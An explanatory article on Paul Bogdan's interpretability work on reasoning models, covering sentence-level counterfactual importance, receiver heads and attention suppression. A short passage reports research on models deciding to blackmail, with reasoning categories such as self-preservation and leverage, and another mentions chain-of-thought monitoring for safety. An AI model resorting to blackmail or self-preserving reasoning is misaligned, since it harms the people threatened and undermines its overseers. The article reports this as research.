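# Paul C. Bogdan on thought anchors and the interpretation of reasoning models

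## Paul C. Bogdan and the case for studying reasoning sentence by sentence

Paul C. Bogdan is a psychology and neuroscience researcher who turned to artificial intelligence in 2025. He works on interpretability, the study of how a language model arrives at what it writes, and especially on the long passages of reasoning that recent models write before they answer. He is co-first author, with Uzay Macar, of two papers that treat the sentence as the basic unit of this reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that have an outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to decisions such as blackmail and to reasoning that omits what influenced it.

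### From psychology to language models

Bogdan was a graduate student in cognitive neuroscience at the University of Illinois, where he won a fellowship for using statistics and machine learning to study trust and social relationships. In 2025, he described himself on Bluesky as a postdoc in psychology and neuroscience at Duke University.

Bogdan calls *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (2025) perhaps his most notable paper. The replication crisis is the run of failures, from about 2012 onward, to reproduce published findings in psychology. Bogdan gathered p-values from 240,355 empirical articles published between 2004 and 2024. A p-value is the probability that random data would show an effect at least as strong as the observed one, and psychologists usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. Bogdan measured the share of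 each article's significant results with p-values of .01 or above, because such results have a poor record in replications. That share fell in every subdiscipline, partly because samples grew. In social psychology, the median sample rose from roughly 80–100 participants to about 250, he wrote in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, where he also names memory as his main research area. Bogdan also found that researchers at the highest-ranked universities tend to publish the weakest p-values, and he attributed two-thirds of that association to a preference for laborious, expensive and subtle topics.

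His first paper on language models, which he wrote alone, appeared in January 2025. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) fed short texts such as "An apple" to two Llama models and recorded their activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. He then trained simple classifiers to predict properties of the text from the activations of a single layer. In the 28-layer model, the features of a single object were easiest to predict from layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects from layers 8 to 12, and four-object analogies from layers 10 to 15. This fits the common view that deeper layers handle more abstract matters. The 80-layer model fits that view poorly, because prediction accuracy for relations and analogies peaked around layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33. Bogdan had no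 settled explanation for this pattern.

In the summer of 2025 he joined the eighth cohort of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. His mentor was Neel Nanda, and *Thought Anchors* came out that June. A coin flip decided the order of the two first authors on each paper, so the order doesn't reflect who did more. Bogdan and Macar shared the research, engineering and writing, but two of the central ideas came from their senior colleagues. Arthur Conmy proposed measuring a sentence's importance by resampling, which means regenerating a trace many times from that sentence onward. Senthooran Rajamanoharan proposed the repeated resampling behind the resilience measure in *Thought Branches*, which counts how many removals it takes before a sentence's content stops reappearing.

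*Thought Branches* appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and is the only paper that the index ML Anthology lists under Bogdan's name. An October 2025 revision of *Thought Anchors* was under review at the same conference, but the index doesn't list it among Nanda's ICLR 2026 papers either, which suggests that the conference rejected it or the authors withdrew it.

### How a model writes its reasoning

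A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it makes a forward pass, in which its layers process the text so far one after another and the last layer's output is turned into a probability for every possible next token. Within the layers, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head gives every earlier token a weight that sets how much that token contributes. In the next step, called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

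A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers. Because the model samples its text, the same question can produce a different trace each time, and sometimes a different answer. A rollout is a new continuation that the model writes after a trace is cut at some point, running from there to a final answer. A hundred rollouts from the same point give a distribution of answers, perhaps 90 right and 10 wrong.

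Bogdan and Macar compare such distributions by their KL divergence, a number for how far one distribution departs from another. For distributions P and Q over the possible answers x,

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

Counterfactual importance, the main measure in *Thought Anchors*, is a KL divergence between the model's answers when a sentence is kept and its answers when that sentence is replaced by one with a different meaning. KL divergence measures how much one distribution, P, differs from another, Q, and is zero when they are identical. If 50% of the answers are right under P and 90% are right under Q, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.37, so the order matters.

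### The argument for the sentence

Bogdan and colleagues argue for studying sentences because interpretability research usually focuses on a single forward pass, which they consider too fine-grained for a model that reads its own output back in. That seems a fair description of the field's habits in 2025. Bogdan's own paper on layers, for example, examines what happens between the first layer and the last when a model processes one short text. The older tools are still useful, though. Two of the three methods in *Thought Anchors* work on attention inside the network and average token-level measurements up to sentences.

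The next premise is that reasoning is long and random. The 20 traces in *Thought Anchors* average 4,208 tokens, and each token comes from its own forward pass and random draw. The traces come from ten mathematics problems chosen for difficulty, and easier problems would give shorter traces. Bogdan and his coauthors ran DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 problems, chose ten from those it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each.

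The length of a model's reasoning also doesn't prove that the text serves a function. In a comment on LessWrong, Bogdan pointed out that a reasoning model will write at some length even about "2 + 2", and that in trivial cases the text is probably best seen as an artifact of training. But he argues that reasoning can serve a function even when it doesn't change the answer. Checking an initial answer may be useful even when the check confirms it, if the check would have overturned the initial answer in 1% to 10% of similar problems.

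Macar and colleagues begin *Thought Branches* with another consequence of this randomness, which is that a single trace is one draw from a huge set of traces the model could have written. Reading that trace closely gives little evidence about which parts mattered. To find out, one has to see what happens when those parts come out differently.

If the computation spans thousands of forward passes, explaining it requires intermediate states, like the activations that researchers inspect within a single pass. In their ICLR slides for *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) propose that the chain of thought plays this role for a reasoning model. The analogy is very good in one respect. For a given model and sampling procedure, the prompt and the text so far determine the probability of every possible continuation. Researchers can therefore stop a trace anywhere and restart it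 without losing information, as resampling requires.

The comparison between text and activations is looser in other respects. Activations are continuous, so a researcher can calculate how a tiny change in one would alter the output. Text is discrete, and one cannot differentiate through the sampling. The slides list both facts among the reasons why reasoning models are hard to interpret. A trace can also leave things out. For example, a model may follow a hint in its prompt without ever mentioning it. *Thought Branches* replies that text can change the outcome even when it poorly explains what goes on inside the network, and that on complex problems a model has to write down its goals and conclusions because the computation is more than one forward pass can do. This reply is therefore strongest for hard tasks and weaker where a single pass would have been enough.

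The first reason for studying sentences rather than some other unit of text is practical. The Alignment Forum version of *Thought Anchors* says there are 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens. The paper's own traces are near the top of that range, averaging 144 sentences of about 29 tokens each. Running 100 rollouts from every sentence of an average trace takes about 14,400 rollouts, compared with about 420,000 from every token. Mapping which parts affect which later parts involves around 10,000 pairs of sentences, compared with nearly nine million pairs of tokens.

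The second reason is that a sentence often expresses a single proposition. Bogdan and colleagues note that sentences often match the reasoning steps a language model identifies when asked to divide a trace, whereas paragraphs are more likely to combine several steps. The match is not always exact. When they had GPT-4o label each sentence by its function, such as planning or computation, they allowed more than one label per sentence. One of their examples of self-checking contains an announcement of a check, a recalculation of a circle's area and a conclusion that the result is correct. One could reasonably count these as three steps.

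The evidence for using sentences is even thinner in the attention analysis, the part of *Thought Anchors* that measures how much attention each sentence receives from later ones. When a reader asked what justified treating the sentence as the unit, Bogdan replied that it was "an assumption baked into the analysis". He and his co-authors had some evidence for it, since tokens within one sentence tended to receive more similar attention than tokens in different sentences, but they had nothing more formal to report. He defended the choice on the grounds that sentences, unlike tokens, make it possible to compare categories such as planning and computation. I think that is a good reason to use sentences, but it doesn't show whether the model's computation actually divides at sentence boundaries. Rerunning the analysis with clauses or paragraphs would be one way to find out.

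All of this depends on models reasoning in text that people can read. The five people named on the slides end their joint takeaways by warning that "this interpretability window may close soon". *Thought Branches* cites a 2025 paper by Tomek Korbak and colleagues whose title similarly calls chain-of-thought monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

### Tokens that fork, sentences that anchor

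In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had already resampled text to find its turning points. They described generation as a branching tree, in which each choice of word determines what can follow. They looked for forking tokens, single tokens where sampling a different token would significantly shift the distribution of outcomes. They estimated that a text is unlikely to reach its end without a major shift of this kind.

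When asked on LessWrong what *Thought Anchors* added, Bogdan conceded that the two resampling approaches are "pretty similar", but said that *Thought Anchors* differed in using sentences and focusing on reasoning models. On the second difference, he reported that a reasoning version of Llama-3.3-70B wrote about ten times as many sentences on challenging multiple-choice questions as the ordinary model did when told to think step by step.

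His inferences from that figure were more tentative. He suspected that an ordinary model is less likely to fix its mistakes, and presumed that such error correction has a high impact on which sentences affect the answer. A mistake matters less if the model usually catches it. He also suspected that reasoning models organise their text more around plans and hierarchies, but said he had no evidence for this and that he and his colleagues ought to test it.

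His remaining argument is that sentences are easier than tokens to analyse afterwards. A researcher can label sentences as plans or calculations and compare their effects, or group similar sentences from many traces, as Bogdan and Macar later did with a model's judgements of job applicants. Working with sentences loses some precision, because resampling from the start of a sentence takes in every fork inside it but doesn't show which word was the fork.

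### What he takes from neuroscience and statistics

People sometimes ask Bogdan, given his background, whether neuroscience is useful for interpretability. His fullest answer is a long comment on a post that called computational neuroscience the field's existing paradigm. He was doubtful because the ideas usually credited to neuroscience, such as representations spread over many neurons, date from a period when psychology, neuroscience and AI were closely mixed. He allows that neuroscientists kept thinking about these ideas while computer science departments mostly set them aside, which might justify the label. But he wasn't sure how much the theoretical advances of 1990 to 2020 contributed to current interpretability.

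He was also unimpressed by the parallels in method. Interpretability researchers disable parts of a network much as neuroscientists disable parts of a brain, but turning something up or down is the most basic manipulation in any experimental science. He found a more convincing parallel in the use of dimensionality reduction to search for cycles in activations. He concluded that computational neuroscience is the best candidate if one must choose a paradigm from outside machine learning, though that "seems like a low bar".

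His earlier career shows most in his advice on statistics. In *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* (2025), Bogdan advised interpretability researchers not to settle for p = .02. In replication attempts in psychology, 74% of findings with p at or below .005 replicated, compared with only 28% of those between .005 and .05. If studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about a quarter of their significant p-values should be above .01. Since data on language models is usually cheap to collect, he said, a researcher with a middling p-value should collect more.

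Bogdan's most emphatic warning is against treating measurements from the same response as independent evidence. They resemble each other, so an analysis that ignores this can go badly wrong. He recorded one layer's activations at every token while a small reasoning model answered 50 questions, then trained a classifier to tell which response a token came from. It was right over 90% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. The result was so high that he worried about an error; a different classifier reached 65%. A classifier trained on such data to test whether a model "knows" its answer is wrong could learn only to recognise the 50 responses.

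This problem came up in *Thought Anchors*. Bogdan and his coauthors wanted to know whether two maps of the links between sentences agreed, and each trace supplied between 1,000 and 40,000 data points. Pooling them all would have produced a tiny p-value that meant very little, so they computed one correlation per trace and counted how many were positive, which was 18 of 20 according to the post and 19 of 20 in a version of the paper. This is much better than pooling, but the 20 traces come in pairs from ten problems, so by Bogdan's own standard they are not fully independent.

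He is less concerned about the other assumptions behind statistical tests, apart from outliers, and thinks that correcting for them often just makes a paper harder to read. One commenter objected that the standard tests for correlations can be far off when the data aren't normally distributed. Bogdan partly conceded, saying that he had usually made the point about comparisons between two groups and that for correlations he would lean towards using ranks instead of raw values.

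In the post, Bogdan sets a stricter standard for handling confounds than is usual. Adding a variable to a linear regression removes only its linear effect, and he warned that the effect of a sentence's position in a trace isn't linear. He wrote that if such a rough correction shrinks a result by a third or a half, a better one might remove it entirely. *Thought Anchors* lists position as a confound in its attention results.

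## Counterfactual importance: how much a sentence changes the answer

Measuring how much a sentence matters requires comparing what a model does after it with what the model would otherwise have done. *Thought Anchors*, by Bogdan, Macar and their colleagues, makes this comparison in three ways. For forced-answer importance, the researchers interrupt the model and demand an answer. For resampling importance, they let the model rewrite the sentence and continue to the end. Counterfactual importance uses the same method as resampling importance but excludes rewrites that mean much the same as the original.

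### Interrupting the model

Researchers used forced answers before *Thought Anchors*, for instance in a 2023 paper by Tamera Lanham and colleagues on whether written reasoning is faithful. To force an answer, a researcher cuts the trace after a sentence and adds the opening words of a final answer, so the model must complete it immediately. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at every sentence. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the KL divergence between the distributions of answers the model gives just before and just after it.

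The method takes little compute because each forced answer is only a few tokens long, and it is still in use. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cuts traces into tenths by length and forces answers from them, using two sets of difficult questions, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

But a forced answer only shows what the model can answer from the text so far, not where the reasoning is heading. Suppose a model on the wrong track decides to convert a number to decimal, and the conversion takes 30 sentences. Its forced answers may stay wrong until the last few lines of arithmetic, even though the right answer became likely as soon as the model chose the method. Judged by forced answers, only the arithmetic would seem important. Something like this happens in the paper's main case study, a problem about a hexadecimal number, where forced answers don't reveal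 the importance of the sentence in which the model switches to a method that works.

### Letting the model continue

Resampling avoids this problem because the model always finishes its reasoning. For a sentence Sᵢ, the researchers generate 100 rollouts from the point just before it. In each one the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ in place of Sᵢ, continues, and reaches an answer A′. They compare these answers with the answers A from 100 rollouts that keep Sᵢ and continue from there. The resampling importance is

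D_KL[p(A′) ‖ p(A)].

Each sentence needs only 100 new rollouts, because the rollouts that start just after one sentence also serve as the rollouts that start just before the next.

The remaining difficulty is that the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and such a rollout reveals little about what the sentence did. Bogdan and colleagues therefore pass each sentence through a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns it into a list of 384 numbers and gives similar lists to sentences of similar meaning. They compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A replacement counts as different, written Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ, when the similarity is below 0.8. Counterfactual importance uses only these replacements:

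importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)].

An invented example shows what the filter does. Suppose the model answers correctly in 80% of the rollouts that keep a sentence and in 30% of those that replace it with a different one. If all wrong answers count as one, the counterfactual importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Now suppose that 70 of the 100 replacements were near copies of the original and also led to the right answer 80% of the time. Without the filter, all 100 replacements together would lead to the right answer 65% of the time, and the resampling importance would be only about 0.06 nats.

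*Thought Anchors* says in its appendix that resampling importance may overestimate sentences that keep coming back in similar form, but in a simple case like this one the measure underestimates them.

KL divergence also doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. A sentence that derails a good solution can score as high as one that fixes a bad one, and a shift from one wrong answer to another also counts. To see whether a sentence helped, one has to compare the accuracy before and after it, which Bogdan and colleagues plot when they show individual traces.

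### The mathematics experiment

The main experiment used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger model R1. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The June 2025 version of the paper uses the ten problems and 20 traces described earlier, but the October revision refers to 20 questions.

The sampling settings matter because they affect which replacements the model writes. Bogdan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which rules out the least likely tokens. A higher temperature would produce stranger replacements and could give different scores for the same sentence.

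They analysed each trace only up to the point where the model had settled on an answer, which they defined as the point after which more than 98% of rollouts agree. Later sentences can barely change the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) study the related question of "epiphenomenal" reasoning, text that accompanies the answer without affecting it.

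Bogdan and colleagues adapted eight categories from earlier work by Constantin Venhoff and others, and used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into them. Their examples below concern the area of a circle.

| Category | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates or interprets the problem | "I need to find the area of a circle" |
| Plan generation | States or chooses what to do next | "I'll solve this by applying the area formula." |
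| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact or formula without calculating | "The formula for the area of a circle is A = πr²." |
| Active computation | Calculates or manipulates expressions | "Substituting r = 5: A = π × 5² = 25π." |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt or re-evaluates, including backtracking | "Wait, I made a mistake earlier." |
| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises intermediate results | "So the area is 25π square cm" |
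| Self-checking | Verifies earlier steps | "Let me verify" |
| Final answer emission | States the final answer | "Therefore, the answer is" |

Active computation makes up 32.7% of the sentences, fact retrieval 20.1%, plan generation 15.5% and uncertainty management 14.0%.

To check the categories, Bogdan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a sentence's label from the activations in the model's last layer. Its average F1 score across the categories was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. They kept all the sentences from any one response together in either the training data or the test data, which guards against the error Bogdan warns about in his advice on statistics. The result suggests that the labels correspond to something the model represents, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o applied each label sensibly.

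Some of GPT-4o's labels are debatable. In the hexadecimal trace, it labelled "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted" as plan generation, although the sentence explains a discrepancy and doesn't propose a next step. It labelled another sentence as uncertainty management, although it also proposes converting the number to check the answer. If many insights were labelled as plan generation, some of the experiment's findings about plans are partly about insights.

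### Plans and doubts outrank calculations

The two main measures rank types of sentences differently. Active computation has the largest effect when measured by forced-answer importance, but plan generation and uncertainty management consistently score higher than fact retrieval and active computation on counterfactual importance.

Bogdan and colleagues say the two measurements disagree because earlier sentences often predetermine the calculations. Once a model has decided to convert a number to decimal, it will almost certainly carry out the multiplications, and it will usually get them right. The forced answer therefore changes when the result is written down, while the full rollouts change when the model commits to the method. Both measurements are valid, but counterfactual importance is the better guide to why one trace succeeded and another failed.

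The sentences the model writes when it tries again fit this explanation. Replacements for planning and uncertainty-management sentences often have a different meaning, while replacements for calculations and restatements of the problem tend to mean the same thing. The model usually replaces a calculation with another calculation, but it often replaces a plan with a different type of sentence. A planning sentence's score therefore partly reflects the difference between planning at that point and not planning, as well as the difference between one plan and another.

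The result concerns category averages. Planning and uncertainty management together account for almost 30% of all sentences, which is too many for most of them to be thought anchors in any meaningful sense. A few decisive sentences could raise a category's average while routine ones, such as "Let me compute each term", have little effect on the answer.

Bogdan and colleagues repeated the experiment on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using the same questions and settings, with ten correct and ten incorrect traces. Planning and uncertainty management again scored higher than computation and fact retrieval. This doesn't justify their conclusion that the pattern reflects fundamental properties of chain-of-thought reasoning that hold beyond specific models. DeepSeek trained both models to imitate R1's reasoning, so the pattern may come from R1. The repetition shows that the result doesn't depend on the underlying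 Qwen network, but it is weak evidence about reasoning models with a different training history.

### Links between pairs of sentences

The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects another. Instead of comparing final answers, the researchers check whether a particular later sentence, S_Fut, still turns up in some form:

importance(Sᵢ → S_Fut) = P(S_Fut appears | Sᵢ kept) − P(S_Fut appears | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ).

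For each rollout, they find the sentence most similar to S_Fut and count it as a match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.8. They then subtract the match rate without Sᵢ from the match rate with it. A positive result means Sᵢ makes the later sentence more likely, and a negative result means it makes it less likely. The formula counts only replacements that differ in meaning, but the pseudocode in the appendix uses all of them. If the actual program follows the pseudocode, it will understate the links from sentences that the model tends to repeat.

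One of the problems is to find how many more 4's than 8's appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. In the incorrect trace, sentence 12 is a proposal to count the 4's in the units place, and it raises the chance of sentence 16, "Starting with the 4's," by 0.39. This link is plausible but not surprising, since a plan to count the 4's would probably lead to counting them.

Later in this trace, sentence 63 gives the difference as 187 − 98 = 89 and raises the chance of sentence 64, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference," by 0.24. Sentence 64 then raises the chance of each of five later checking sentences by 0.25 to 0.32. Other sentences make checking less likely. For example, when the model adds up its 4's and gets 187, the chance that it later rechecks the hundreds place falls by 0.22.

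The right answer is 90. The model counted 48 fours in the units place when there are 49, and in sentence 83 it rechecked the hundreds place, where its count was already correct. The links show doubt leading to checks, but one has to read the checks to see that the model rechecked the wrong place.

Several of the smaller links between sentences could easily be due to chance. Bogdan and colleagues describe a group of influences on one sentence, ranging from 0.06 to 0.12, as sizeable, but with 100 rollouts on each side, the difference between two proportions near 50% has a standard error of about 0.07. A long trace also has thousands of sentence pairs, which makes it easier to find some that appear linked by chance. The measure captures the total effect of one sentence on another, including any effect that passes through the sentences in between. To isolate the direct effect, Bogdan and colleagues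 developed attention suppression, which blocks later attention to a sentence.

### What could mislead the measure

A sentence can have low counterfactual importance even when its content is essential. If the model would have made the same point two sentences later anyway, replacing the sentence doesn't change the answer. *Thought Anchors* acknowledges that it doesn't fully deal with such overdetermined content. Macar and Bogdan later addressed this problem in *Thought Branches* with resilience and counterfactual++ importance, which track whether the removed content comes back.

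Error correction causes a similar problem. A wrong calculation that the model usually corrects will get a low score, because the final answer is still right. The sentence in which the model corrects it may get a high score. So the contrast between calculations and expressions of doubt may partly reflect how well these models correct their own arithmetic. Bogdan and colleagues say they didn't formally examine this. A model that rarely checked its work might well show a different ranking, as Bogdan suspected when he compared reasoning models with ordinary ones.

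The similarity filter could also understate the importance of calculations relative to plans. Its threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different, whatever their meaning. Embedding models also tend to give high similarity to sentences that differ only in a number. If the model writes 48 where it had written 49, the filter may treat the two sentences as equivalent and discard the replacement that would have changed the answer. I think this possible bias is the most serious doubt about the main result, and one of the easiest to test, since a language model could judge whether two sentences make the same claim.

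For some sentences, very few replacements pass the filter. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates vary a lot when there are fewer than about ten. With ten rollouts, an accuracy of 30% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for 100 rollouts. Small samples also inflate estimates of KL divergence on average, because two samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly. But fewer replacements pass the filter for calculations than for plans, so this bias should raise the scores of calculations relative to those of plans and can't explain why plans score higher.

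Position is harder to rule out as an explanation. Problem-setup sentences come about a tenth of the way through a trace on average and have moderately high importance, while final-answer sentences come about nine-tenths of the way through and have the lowest. Self-checking sentences, which mostly fall in the second half, also score low. A late sentence has less reasoning left to influence, whatever it says. Bogdan and colleagues plot each category's importance against its average position, but this doesn't control for position. Comparing plans and calculations from the same stretch of the same trace would be more convincing.

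Twenty traces are also a small sample, even though they contain nearly 2,900 sentences, and the choice of problems matters too. When a model solves a problem about half the time, it often has to choose between a good approach and a bad one, and a planning sentence is a natural place to make that choice. More problems of the same kind would make the averages more precise but wouldn't show whether the pattern holds for easier or harder ones.

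Samples are this small partly because resampling takes so much computation. If the average rollout is half as long as a full trace, resampling every sentence of an average trace takes about 30 million tokens, roughly 7,000 times the length of the trace. Published rollouts help only with questions about the unmodified model. The LessWrong post *Exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads* starts from one of the original traces and tests whether disabling certain attention heads changes the importance of planning and uncertainty management, so it needed new rollouts. It used 12 on a single problem, which is enough to detect only very large effects.

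### Beyond mathematics

*Thought Branches*, by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, was the first paper to apply the measure to a very different task, a scenario in which the model can resort to blackmail. They ran 100 rollouts per sentence on 20 traces from each of four models. The scenario has no correct answer, so they compared how often the model chose blackmail. They replaced most of the mathematical categories with new ones such as leverage identification, urgency and self-preservation. The measure transfers easily, but the ranking of categories doesn't, because a sentence that would count as planning in mathematics may belong in another category when the model is deciding whether to threaten someone.

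*Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, another LessWrong post, presents a more direct challenge. It applies the method to legal cases, using a switch in the model's verdict to test whether a sentence mattered. The anchors there were mostly fact-retrieval sentences, not plans. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since KL divergence would register a large change in a verdict's probability even if the verdict stayed the same. Still, this difference in scoring doesn't obviously explain why recalling facts would matter more than planning.

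A likelier explanation is that sentences matter most where the task leaves the model a real choice. A hard mathematics problem supplies the facts, but the model has to find a method. In a legal case, the method may be fairly routine, and the verdict may depend on which facts and rules the model brings up. If that is right, planning sentences should also no longer rank highest on mathematics problems with an obvious method and long arithmetic.

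## Receiver heads and dependencies between sentences

Resampling can show that a sentence matters, but not how the network later uses it. To study this, Bogdan, Macar and their colleagues searched for receiver heads, which are attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. They also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed.

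### How to find a receiver head

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 attention heads, 40 in each of its 48 layers. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues took the attention weights from every token in a trace to every earlier token and averaged them for each pair of sentences. In the resulting table, each row represents a sentence that attends, and each column a sentence that receives attention.

They then averaged down each column to get a sentence's vertical attention score, the attention it receives from later sentences. They left out the four sentences immediately after it, since heads tend to attend to recent text whatever it contains. This gives each head a list of scores v₁ to vₙ, one per sentence. The kurtosis of that list measures how far the head's attention narrows to a few sentences:

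kurtosis = (1/n) Σ (vᵢ − v̄)⁴ / s⁴,

where v̄ is the mean score and s the standard deviation. Because of the fourth power, a few extreme scores dominate the sum. Bogdan's example is a trace of 100 sentences in which 99 receive no attention and one receives a lot. The kurtosis is then about 98. It would be about 8 if ten of the sentences shared the attention equally, and 1 if fifty did. A bell-shaped distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

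Longer traces allow higher kurtosis. If one sentence out of 20 receives all the attention, the kurtosis is only about 18. This doesn't matter when researchers compare heads on the same traces, but it does when they compare models that write traces of different lengths.

Kurtosis also doesn't depend on which sentences receive the attention. A head that always attended to the opening sentence would score as high as one that attended to the decisive plan, so kurtosis alone can't show that receiver heads pick out important sentences.

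### Do receiver heads pick out important sentences?

The same heads tend to have high kurtosis across the data. When Bogdan and colleagues split their data in half, the heads' kurtosis in one half correlated at .67 with their kurtosis in the other. The top heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of .60. But randomly chosen heads also had a high correlation, at .45, so receiver heads look more like the extreme end of a common tendency than a separate kind of component.

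Planning, uncertainty-management and self-checking sentences receive most of this attention. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, each of these categories received more than both fact retrieval and active computation, with p-values of .01 or less. Bogdan and colleagues averaged over the top 16 heads for the Qwen model but the top 64 for the Llama model, because 64 gave more pronounced differences there. The same categories ranked highest either way, but choosing the number after seeing the results makes the p-values less trustworthy.

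Self-checking sentences receive a lot of attention but have low counterfactual importance. Later text may refer back to a check even when the check changed nothing.

A more direct test compares the attention a sentence receives with its effect on later sentences in the resampling experiment. The rank correlation between the two averaged .22 and was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. This is a weak relationship, in which one ranking accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, the LessWrong post on legal cases, also found that attention only weakly tracked causal importance.

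Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights aren't a causal measure and recommend receiver-head scores mainly because they take little compute. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a later paper on making a model's reasoning less useful for training copies of it, relies on the scores more heavily and treats the sentences with the highest scores as thought anchors. In traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, many of these were planning or self-reflective sentences. This repeats the finding about attention in a smaller model, but it doesn't show that changing those sentences would change the answer.

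Researchers can also study importance through internal signals other than attention. In *Reasoning Models Know What’s Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict the importance of reasoning steps, and found that a model's activations contain more information about importance than the tokens do. This makes it more plausible that the network represents which steps matter, but not that receiver heads are the best place to look for that representation.

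A sentence's position also affects its score in two opposite ways, which don't necessarily cancel out. Each token divides a fixed amount of attention among everything before it, which lowers the scores of late sentences. In an example from Bogdan and colleagues, two sentences each get 50% of the attention early in a trace, while later on, ten sentences get 10% each. But a late sentence is also closer to the sentences that can attend to it, which raises its score.

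The researchers found no sign in exploratory checks that position invalidated their findings, and they corrected for it only by leaving out the four nearest sentences. Position is more likely to distort the ranking of categories than the ranking of heads, because planning, calculation and checking tend to come at different points in a trace.

### What happens without them

If receiver heads matter for reasoning, switching them off should hurt the model more than switching off other heads. Bogdan and colleagues tested this on 32 MATH problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time, with 16 attempts at each. They switched off the heads with the highest kurtosis and compared the effect with that of switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers. Matching the layers was necessary because this model's receiver heads are more common in late layers.

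| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference to accuracy. With 256 removed, accuracy in the two conditions differed by only about four points, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. The difference was significant only with 512 removed (p = .02). It remained when the researchers excluded attempts that ran out of space before reaching an answer.

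This is modest evidence. Bogdan himself advises interpretability researchers not to settle for p = .02, and more attempts would have been a straightforward way to strengthen the result. The number of heads is a bigger problem. The 512 heads are more than a quarter of the model's heads, while the analysis of sentence categories used only 16. Most of the 512 are therefore receiver heads only in a loose sense, and the experiment provides little evidence about the few that fit the description best. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that removing a small number of heads has little effect because a long trace gives the model many chances to correct itself.

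In the small LessWrong experiment, with 12 rollouts on one problem, the counterfactual importance of planning sentences roughly doubled without the receiver heads, while that of calculations fell. This is surprising because removing the heads that attend to plans might be expected to make plans matter less. With so few rollouts, the result is best treated as a reason to run a larger test.

### Reasoning models and ordinary models

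Bogdan and colleagues tested whether training a model to reason produces receiver heads by giving the same traces to the base version of Qwen-14B, which hadn't had the reasoning training. The most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention through the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. But the same comparison for Llama-8B showed no such difference, and the researchers call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous". The base model also hadn't generated the traces and might not have generated text like them, so some of the difference in Qwen could come from the unfamiliar style.

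*Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Thinking with Gemma-3-4B-IT, an ordinary model trained to follow instructions, on school-level arithmetic problems. The experiment defined receiver heads as the top 1% of heads in each model, so their similar shares (1.04% in the Qwen model and 1.10% in Gemma) follow from that definition. Receiver heads were concentrated in the second half of the Qwen model's layers, but were mostly in early layers in Gemma.

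Reasoning training may not be the cause, because the models come from different companies and the experiment didn't match the lengths of their traces. Other evidence on the location of receiver heads is also mixed. Bogdan and colleagues found no trend towards later layers in Llama-8B, whereas *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* found its receiver heads in later layers. Comparing the thinking and non-thinking versions of one model, on traces of equal length, would isolate the effect of reasoning training much better.

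### Blocking attention to one sentence

Attention suppression measures how much one sentence in a finished trace affects a particular later sentence, without generating new text. The researchers first run the model over the trace normally and record its next-token probabilities at every position. They then run it again while preventing all later tokens from attending to one chosen sentence. At each later token, they calculate the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities and take its logarithm. They average these values over the tokens in a later sentence to get the chosen sentence's effect on it.

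Repeating this for every sentence produces a full matrix of links between sentences. An average trace needs about 144 extra passes over existing text, compared with 14,400 rollouts for resampling.

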